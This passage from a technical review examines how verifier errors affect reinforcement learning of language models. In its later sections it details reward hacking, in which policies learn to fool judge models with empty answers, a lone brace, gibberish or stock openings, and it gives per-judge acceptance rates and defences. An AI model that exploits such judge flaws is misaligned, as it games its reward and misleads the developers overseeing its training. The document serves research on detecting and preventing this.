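| 5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 3.81 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.48 |

J is 0.7 in each of the last three columns, but the gaps differ widely. On hard questions, false positives do much more damage than false negatives because they shrink the advantage of a rare right answer, as happened with the lenient science judge. False negatives do more damage on easy questions. J is therefore an exact measure of the lost signal only when the algorithm doesn't divide by σ.

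Groups vary widely around these averages. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the false-positive rate is 20%, there is an 83% chance that the verifier accepts some of them but not all. GRPO then reinforces the accepted ones. Random errors favour different wrong answers each time, so these updates mostly cancel out over many groups. The updates add up if the verifier always accepts the same kind of wrong answer.

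### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues use the gap to predict the course of training. If w is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly and η is the learning rate, their simplest model gives

rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. The paper concludes that, as long as J is positive, random errors change only how fast the policy learns. Given enough steps, the policy should become as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, provided that it sometimes finds a right answer to begin with.

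To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupted the verdicts at different rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

But real training runs end before the policy catches up. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards in these experiments. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

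Under this model, catching up can take a long time. When nearly every answer is right, σ is small, so a perfect verifier gives the rare wrong answer a large negative advantage. False negatives keep σ from shrinking, which keeps that advantage smaller. Late in training, cutting the remaining errors tenfold multiplies the total number of steps by about three without false negatives, but by ten with them. If training also penalizes drift from a reference model, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and longer training may not close the gap at all.

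In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed all the rewards for a share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% when none were. The average J is only 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%, where the model learned nothing. The starting score is so low that some of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in a readable form.

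Other models tolerate far fewer wrong verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They trained without the usual clipping rule, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. The effect of wrong verdicts therefore depends on the policy and the algorithm as well as on J.

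### Errors that affect a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters which verdicts go wrong together. They trained two models on MBPP, the collection of short Python tasks, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. Each error reversed the results for a whole group of rollouts or for some part of it, always at a rate of 10%. The models' best scores on 90 other tasks were:

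| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results of one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result of one rollout | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and errors in single rollouts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of these scores come from only one or two runs, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests a reason for the difference. Reversing the verdicts for a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. At a 10% error rate, 90% of groups are unaffected and the average update is 0.8 × A. If the verifier errs on each rollout separately at the same rate, only 43% of groups of eight have no errors. When all eight rollouts are wrong, accepting all of them also does no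 harm, but accepting only one does.

With whole-group errors, Qwen3 8B's score late in training stayed within a point of the clean result at error rates up to 20% and was about two points below it at 30%. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. The best score dropped to 0.817 at 40% and to 0.599 at 50%. Even at 50%, the model beat its untrained score of 0.487, partly because the researchers did not corrupt the penalty for missing code blocks.

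Gupta and Joshi list this paper as advising developers to put precision first, but its current version says that the experiments can't establish such a preference. For each group, the software chose independently at random whether to turn all passes into failures and whether to turn all failures into passes. If it did only one, every rollout got the same reward and there was no update. If it did both, every advantage changed sign. Swapping the false-negative and false-positive rates therefore leaves the possible updates and their probabilities unchanged, apart from the effect of the format penalty. The best score was 0.878 with 5% false negatives and 50% false positives, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. This difference is not good evidence for putting precision first, because it comes from two single runs that should have had nearly the same training signal.

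Plesner and colleagues also tried real judge models, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the correct programs their own policies produced, but the smaller judge had lower precision. The researchers did only one run per judge and did not establish that the policy had learned to exploit the smaller one. Still, a decline like this would not be expected from random errors with a positive J.

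### Errors with a pattern

An error is systematic when it depends on some property of the question or the response, such as a particular word or format. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the error rates change during training. A value of J measured at the start then no longer describes the verifier.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors with sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can give perfect verdicts. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models for 500 steps. The table shows how often one attempt at a new sum was right:

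| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
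| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The false negatives tied to the LaTeX marker did almost no lasting harm, because the models stopped using the marker and then learned as usual. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. However, a policy can't avoid some systematic false negatives, such as those from a verifier that rejects everything in one domain.

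The systematic false positives did much more harm. When the checker tolerated errors of up to 10%, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. The responses in almost every group then received the same verdict, so learning stopped. When the word "Certainly" triggered the false positives, the models began their responses with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but they had little left to learn from once every response earned a reward.

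With "python", training replaced working arithmetic with invented results. In one example, the policy wrote a short program for the sum above and made up its output, −33.054. The checker rewarded the response, although the right answer is 79.637.

These patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32B model. But an error can harm a policy only if the policy's responses trigger it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. False positives for responses of a certain length were hard to exploit and mostly slowed learning. The effect of "python" also depended on how often it earned a reward. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it.

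### Similar error rates, opposite outcomes

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" by what usually accompanies each word. They define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the responses that contain it:

C = (sum of the true advantages of responses with the trigger) / (number of such responses)

C is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than others for the same question, and negative if they are right less often. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

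| Phrase | Frequency before training | C | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but training with "to the result" left the model with two-thirds of its answers right, while training with "reason step by" left it with almost none. The first phrase belongs to a normal explanation of an addition, whereas the second comes from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat endlessly without answering. About 84% of the untrained model's answers were wrong, so neither phrase could have produced an initial false-positive rate above about 15%. J was therefore at least 0.85 in both cases, and at that level random errors would be expected to slow learning only slightly.

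Rare phrases with a negative C, such as "let me verify", faded before they became common. Rare phrases with a positive C spread along with the right answers that contained them, and the true reward levelled off early.

A checker with a lower error rate can lead to a worse outcome. When the checker tolerated errors in only one direction, such as answers that were too high, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than when it tolerated both. But the final result was worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided rewards trained the model to overestimate, whereas errors in both directions had roughly balanced out.

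These experiments use one simple task and errors that the researchers designed, while real verifiers combine several kinds of error at once. Still, the experiments help explain why weak code tests did so little harm in Zhang's study. Each wrong program there earned a reward only on its own task, whereas "Python" earned one on every question.

### When accepted errors crowd out right answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for when wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. They also replace the separate steps of training with gradient flow, in which the model's weights change continuously in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

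Responses fall into three groups: right answers (G), wrong answers that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which points in the direction that makes the group more likely. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive when changes that favour right answers over rejected answers also favour accepted errors over right answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q. As accepted errors become more common, they contribute more of the reward, which can make them even more common.

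The condition also shows why random false positives are safer. If the policy can't distinguish the wrong answers that the verifier accepts from those it rejects, s_H equals s_N. The left side then becomes −(1 − q) |s_G − s_N|², which is never positive, so the accepted wrong answers can't become more likely relative to right answers.

Accuracy can rise even while q grows. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are right. If acceptance rises to 70% and q rises from 20% to 40%, accuracy increases to 42%. If acceptance rises only to 60% with the same increase in q, accuracy falls to 36%, although the reward has gone up.

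In simulations of a simple choice problem, accuracy and reward both improved when q started at 10%. When q started at 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues found the same kind of decline in a language model. They asked Qwen2-0.5B to replace a string of digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were right. The shortcut of copying the hint was easy to find, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included copied hints.

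A developer could not have discovered this from the training data alone, because the questions, rollouts and verdicts would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were right. The researchers prove that no monitor can detect wrong answers that were accepted from such records without other information about which answers are correct.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows how common they are, it is possible to adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. (This is a different team from the one that removed conflicts between domains' gradients.) The first, backward correction, replaces each reward r with

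(r − FP) / J

For the verifier with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. A right answer then earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction becomes unstable when J is small. With 50% false positives and 40% false negatives, J is 0.1 and the two rewards are +5 and −5, so each wrong verdict has a large effect.

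The second method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It gives accepted answers a weight of FN and rejected ones a weight of FN − 1, here 0.1 and −0.9. These weights average to zero for right answers and to −J for wrong ones. On average, this moves the policy away from wrong answers, in the same direction as true rewards would.

As with a judge's soft scores, standard GRPO would turn 1.14 and −0.29 into the same advantages as 1 and 0, because it standardises rewards within each group. This would completely cancel both the backward correction and the forward weights, so Cai and colleagues don't standardise the corrected values. Egashira and colleagues say their correction effectively changes the learning rate. Some of its benefit over standard GRPO may come from this change to the algorithm rather than from a better estimate of the reward.

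To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent about a tenth of the answers that rules had rejected to TinyV, the small judge from Xu and colleagues' work. Suppose the rules accept 300 of 1,000 answers and TinyV overturns 6 of 70 sampled rejections. That suggests about 60 false negatives among all 700 rejections, so the estimated rate is 60 / 360, or 17%. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

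| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rules | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Judge alone | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rules, some rejections rechecked | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| The same, with forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction beat rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking without forward correction did worse than rules alone in three of the four models, although Xu and colleagues found that the same judge helped. One possible reason is that Cai and colleagues rechecked only a sample, so two rollouts with the same right answer could get different rewards.

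El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates of reward models on labelled examples and used those rates to correct GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that were not purely random. They flipped 20% of the verdicts on wrong answers and either 5% or 45% of those on right answers, depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward method and 31.9% with the forward one, so the corrections can work even when their assumption doesn't strictly hold. Surprisingly, the uncorrected score was below the model's 20.3% before training, even though J was between 0.35 and 0.75, which should only have slowed learning. Because this baseline is so weak, the gain may overstate what the corrections would add elsewhere.

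Neither correction can repair an error that rewards the policy for a particular behavior. With the "python" checker, backward correction would give every accepted response the same higher value, whether its answer was right or invented. Cai and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis that when a feature of the response affects both the verdict and the direction of the update, correcting for average error rates leaves a covariance term.

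Errors that depend on the question cause a similar problem. With the wrong key for the electron question, the verifier accepts 1/3 and rejects 1/9, so J is −1 for those two answers. If a correction assumes the dataset's average J, for example 0.7, it will strengthen the update in the wrong direction. This would explain why forward correction did not help with wrong reference answers in Zhu and Kang's work.

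In Lv and colleagues' experiment, J was also −1 for the questions with reversed rewards, but the policy still learned. One difference is that those rewards accepted any wrong answer, whereas Zhu and Kang's labels favoured particular mistakes.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. This conflicts with the J analysis, by which a policy should learn nothing from rewards unrelated to the answers. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

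Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- GRPO's clipping rule may reinforce what the model already tends to do. This Qwen model often reasons in a code-like style that works well on mathematics.
- The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
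- The strength of the model may matter more than its family. A third group of researchers calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and also found gains in models other than Qwen.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open. It affects much of the evidence on verifiers, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. If a new judge raises a Qwen model's score on an old mathematics benchmark, the researchers should show that random rewards don't produce a similar gain, and repeat the test with another model family and newer problems.

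## How a policy learns to fool a judge model, and what prevents it

In the "python" experiments, the policy learned to exploit an error that the researchers had planted, but judge models also have flaws of this kind naturally. Many sometimes accept an answer with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a sentence that introduces a solution without giving one. A policy can learn to give such an answer to every question.

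### From one lucky rollout to a habit

Suppose seven of eight rollouts try to explain why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and all seven get it wrong. The eighth stops after a stock opening phrase, and the judge accepts it. GRPO gives this rollout an advantage of +2.65. As the empty answer spreads, later groups might look like this:

| Stage | Empty answers, accepted | Real attempts, accepted | Real attempts, rejected | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
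|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 1 | 0 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Spreading | 4 | 1 | 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Nearly universal | 7 | 0 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Locked in | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

At first, the empty answer becomes more likely because it is the only one to earn a reward. Later, it becomes more likely because real attempts fail more often. A right answer never earns more than an empty one that the judge accepts. Once all eight rollouts are empty and accepted, the group produces no update, so training does not move the policy back toward real attempts.

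A policy can start learning to fool a judge model from a rare mistake. Huang and colleagues used 1,024 questions with eight rollouts each per training step, so a policy that gave an empty answer once in a thousand attempts would still give about eight in every step. The habit is probably also easy to learn, because models often begin a real solution with a stock phrase and the policy only has to learn to stop after that phrase.

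### Two runs that went wrong

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a run that reached the last stage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the web, with four rollouts per question and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They used REINFORCE with normalised rewards instead of GRPO, so the advantages above don't apply exactly, but REINFORCE also reinforces responses that earn more than the average reward.

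During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy drifted far from its starting point despite a small penalty for doing so. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions, it answered 94% of them with the same two-word heading and nearly all the rest with a stock opening sentence. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training had worked very well.

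Whether a policy finds such an answer seems to depend partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026) in which five of ten runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. The empty outputs took hold within about 170 steps.

The judge in Huang and colleagues' failed run had looked like an improvement. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small model that had worked well in their hybrid verifier, and wanted it to reason more concisely. They had it judge answers to 1,000 questions, kept the responses whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of them. The precision and recall below are for answers that the rules had not accepted:

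| | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 68% | 73% |
| Recall | 49% | 62% |
| Policy's best average in mathematics | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Deceptive answers accepted in a later test | 12.3% | 18.8% |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, but the policy trained with it did worse, scoring only slightly above the 55.0% reached with rules alone.

To find out why, the researchers sampled answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o, a more trusted judge that played no part in training, grade them. They used its verdicts as an oracle reward. The training reward and the oracle reward stayed close for about 450 steps, then the training reward jumped. The oracle reward fell steeply towards the end of the run, and benchmark accuracy collapsed.

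Most of the answers that fooled the judge were either a single symbol or a long run of meaningless characters. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was a single opening brace. The judge treated the brace as a set containing only 0.3, and treated that set as equivalent to the number. The rules in the hybrid verifier didn't prevent this, because the verifier sends every answer they reject to the judge.

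The same judge failed on two other datasets. On the Skywork-OR1 problems, the two rewards diverged at about step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the policy trained with rules alone. On general science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%, while the policy trained with rules alone scored 41.4%.

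Fine-tuning may not be the only reason the fine-tuned judge was easier to fool. In the accuracy tests, the original judge received the reference and the answer without the question, and its prompt included an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned judge received the question too, but its prompt had no such instruction. If the original judge kept its prompt during training, the prompt alone could have made it harder to fool.

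### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues tested judges with ten empty answers: blanks, punctuation marks, and stock headings and openings in four languages. They paired each one with about 18,000 questions from five collections, three of them in mathematics. Since none of the ten answers anything, every acceptance is a false positive. The last column gives the rate for the most successful empty answer on any one collection:

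| Judge | Released | Average accepted | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2024 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge, trained as a judge | 2024 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained as a judge | 2025 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
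| o1 | 2024 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| RM-7B, trained as a judge | 2025 | 1.1% | 11.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a human-annotated benchmark for judges. That is about as often as GPT-4o, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty answers.

The averages also hide large differences between problem sets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on a collection covering many subjects, but 28.2% on AIME problems. GPT-4o accepted 3.6% on AIME problems and 21.5% on the much easier GSM8K.

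The newest general-purpose model in the table dates from May 2025. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers work up to September 2026, but its acceptance rates for empty answers are for older judges. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but this needs testing because the stronger models in the table are not consistently safer.

### Why an empty answer can pass

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes ignored the policy's answer, solved the question itself, and returned YES if its own result matched the reference. They suggest that other large models do the same.

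Their data allow a rough test of this idea. They also asked four of the judges to reason step by step, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. If the judges were solving the questions, they should accept more empty answers on easy problems than on hard ones. GSM8K has the easiest problems here and AIME the hardest:

| Judge | Verdict | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
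| | After reasoning | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Direct | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| | After reasoning | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Direct | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| | After reasoning | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | Direct | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| | After reasoning | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

When the judges reasoned, all four followed the expected pattern, especially the two small models, which can solve most GSM8K problems but very few from AIME. Without reasoning, however, the Llama models accepted empty answers just as often on AIME as on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B can't have solved most of the AIME problems, especially in a one-word reply. The reasoning judges' mistakes could therefore plausibly come from solving the problems themselves, but the mistakes in direct verdicts must have another cause, perhaps a tendency to answer YES.

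Huang and colleagues suggest instead that a judge that reasons before its verdict writes a lot of text, which the policy's answer can steer, as the lone brace did. They tested judges on 471 mathematics questions with 13 kinds of deceptive answer, including symbols, gibberish, assurances that the answer is right, and fake instructions to the judge. The two sizes of xVerify, which give a verdict without reasoning, accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of these answers on average. General-Verifier, which reasons first, accepted 7.7%, and the team's own fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8%.

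But judges that don't reason can also be fooled. Most of the general-purpose models in Zhao and colleagues' main test gave only a YES or a NO, and the Llama models still accepted most empty answers. xVerify and RM-7B both learned to give direct verdicts by training on large numbers of labelled answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features of the text. That explanation fits both sets of results better than the absence of reasoning does.

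A larger judge isn't reliably safer either. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on real answers hardly agreed with GPT-4o's. Acceptance of empty answers rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. In Huang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally did better, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which specialises in mathematics, accepted 12.0% of the deceptive answers, ten times as many as the general Qwen2.5-72B.

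Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the answers in one paper and 1.2% in the other. The answers and questions differed, but much of the gap is probably due to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt includes the question, while Huang and colleagues' prompt for untrained judges omits it and adds a warning against nonsense.

### Leaving out the question

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the question directly by removing it from the prompt, so that the judge received only the reference answer and the policy's response:

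| Collection | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Many subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

A judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen, so these results also support the self-solving explanation. For mathematics, hiding the question from the judge is the easiest defence to apply, because it adds no computation and needs no new training.

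Hiding the question from the judge works less well for free-form answers. On NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-ended questions, the larger judge still accepted half of the empty answers. A judge may also need the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent, for example when an angle is given without its unit. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the question in mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, which leaves much of science without this protection.

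### Teaching a judge to reject openings

A developer can also train the judge on examples of empty answers. Banning a list of phrases would not be enough, because GPT-4o also accepted paraphrases of the stock openings, including one that it accepted on half of the GSM8K questions.

Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from RM-7B's training data, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. That sentence usually restates the task without answering it, so they labelled all 20,000 as wrong. They added these to the original 160,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. They made sure none of the ten test answers was among the new examples.

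The new judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and never more than 2.9%. It agreed with human annotators about as well as RM-7B did. It was half a point less accurate than RM-7B on VerifyBench and 1.9 points more accurate on the harder version of that benchmark.

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary training on labelled answers, which cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions then removed most of what was left, especially on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

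These figures come from fixed lists of answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report a training run with Master-RM as the judge, so it's unclear whether a policy would find other answers that fool it. They also note that their examples cover only the beginnings of solutions, and that phrases from the end, such as a claim to have checked the result, might fool a judge just as easily.

*AdvJudge-Zero* used training runs to test a defence that fine-tunes the judge on answers known to fool it. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it across two datasets. But the hardened judges still accepted newly found strings between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so a developer who uses this method should expect to repeat the fine-tuning.

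### Judges trained to give only a verdict

Huang and colleagues followed up their tests with a training run that used the larger xVerify model, with three billion parameters, as the second stage of the hybrid verifier. They again compared the reward with GPT-4o's verdicts:

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.508 | 0.505 | 15.2% |
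| 350 | 0.534 | 0.530 | 17.2% |
| 450 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.556 | 0.553 | 21.7% |

The two rewards never differed by more than 0.004. Accuracy was highest at the end, slightly above that of the best run with the original DeepSeek judge.

This is the strongest evidence for any of these defences because it comes from a policy in training. But it is a single run with one policy on one mathematics dataset, and it continued for only 100 steps after the other judge failed. xVerify also differs from that judge in size and training data, so the absence of reasoning may not be what protected it. GPT-4o is an imperfect reference too, since it accepts some empty answers. The rising accuracy on AIME is therefore reassuring, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's verdicts.

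General-Verifier reasons before giving a verdict, and both teams found it easy to fool, yet Huang and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking when they trained with it on three datasets. They also saw none with the original DeepSeek judge, although it accepted 12.3% of the deceptive answers. They suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find these weaknesses. If so, a judge that is safe for one policy may fail with a stronger one.

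### The dispute over reasoning judges

ByteDance Seed, by contrast, argues that a policy can find loopholes in a judge that doesn't reason, and that detailed reasoning makes those loopholes harder to exploit. Its evidence is Seed-Thinking-Verifier's much higher accuracy on difficult but genuine answers, but it reports no test with empty or deceptive ones. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge shows that a judge with such accuracy can still be easy to fool.

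Asking the judge to reason wasn't a reliable defence in Zhao and colleagues' tests either. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance of empty answers on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. On the multi-subject collection, it lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised it for the 7B model from 9.0% to 34.6%.

The conflict may be smaller than it seems. ByteDance Seed trained its judge through reinforcement learning, while Zhao and colleagues only asked general-purpose models to reason. Huang and colleagues trained their judge, but it has only 1.5 billion parameters and learned by imitating a selection of its own outputs. A large judge trained specifically for verification could be much harder to fool than those tested by Zhao or Huang and their colleagues.

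Some evidence for this comes from tasks without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which policies learned to exploit judges that didn't reason, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained with reasoning judges did well even according to a stronger "gold" judge, but partly by learning to write text that fooled that judge too. They won 89.6% of comparisons in a creative-writing benchmark that way. A reference answer leaves less room for persuasion, so this may not happen in mathematics or science. Until someone tests a judge like ByteDance Seed's in the same way as xVerify, a trained judge that gives only a verdict is the safer choice where it is accurate enough.

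Some of these defences can work together. A rule can reject any answer without a letter or digit before the judge reads it. This would have stopped the lone brace but not the gibberish or the stock headings. In mathematics, the judge can also work without seeing the question. But the evidence for all these defences is thin. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

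### Why a flaw shared by many questions is worse

The empty answers are dangerous partly because they work almost everywhere. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the two-word heading that took over Zhao and colleagues' run on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the collection. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain why this matters. (They are not the team that studied partial credit for code.)

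A policy uses the same weights for every question. When it earns a reward for an answer to one question, it becomes more likely to give that answer to others, and when the verifier rejects the answer, it becomes less likely to. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on a share u of the questions, and V is the policy's overall pass rate. Without division by σ, the answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. If the policy gives this answer equally often everywhere, and every question influences the others equally, the combined push on it is proportional to

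u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

With a pass rate of 40%, an answer that the verifier wrongly accepts on 60% of questions becomes more common, while one it wrongly accepts on 10% disappears. The formula doesn't include the verifier's overall false-positive rate, so two verifiers with the same rate can have opposite effects.

The threshold is lower when the pass rate is lower. On questions as hard as those Z.ai chose for GLM-5, V starts near zero, so even a flaw that affects a small share of questions could spread. If the policy learns quickly enough how to solve the questions, the threshold rises and the wrong answer may fade again.

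Li and colleagues derived a more general version that weights each question by the policy's tendency to give the answer there. In this version, u is the share of the total weight that falls on questions where the answer works. They tested this on 64 multiplication problems, using a transformer small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the false-positive rate stayed the same.

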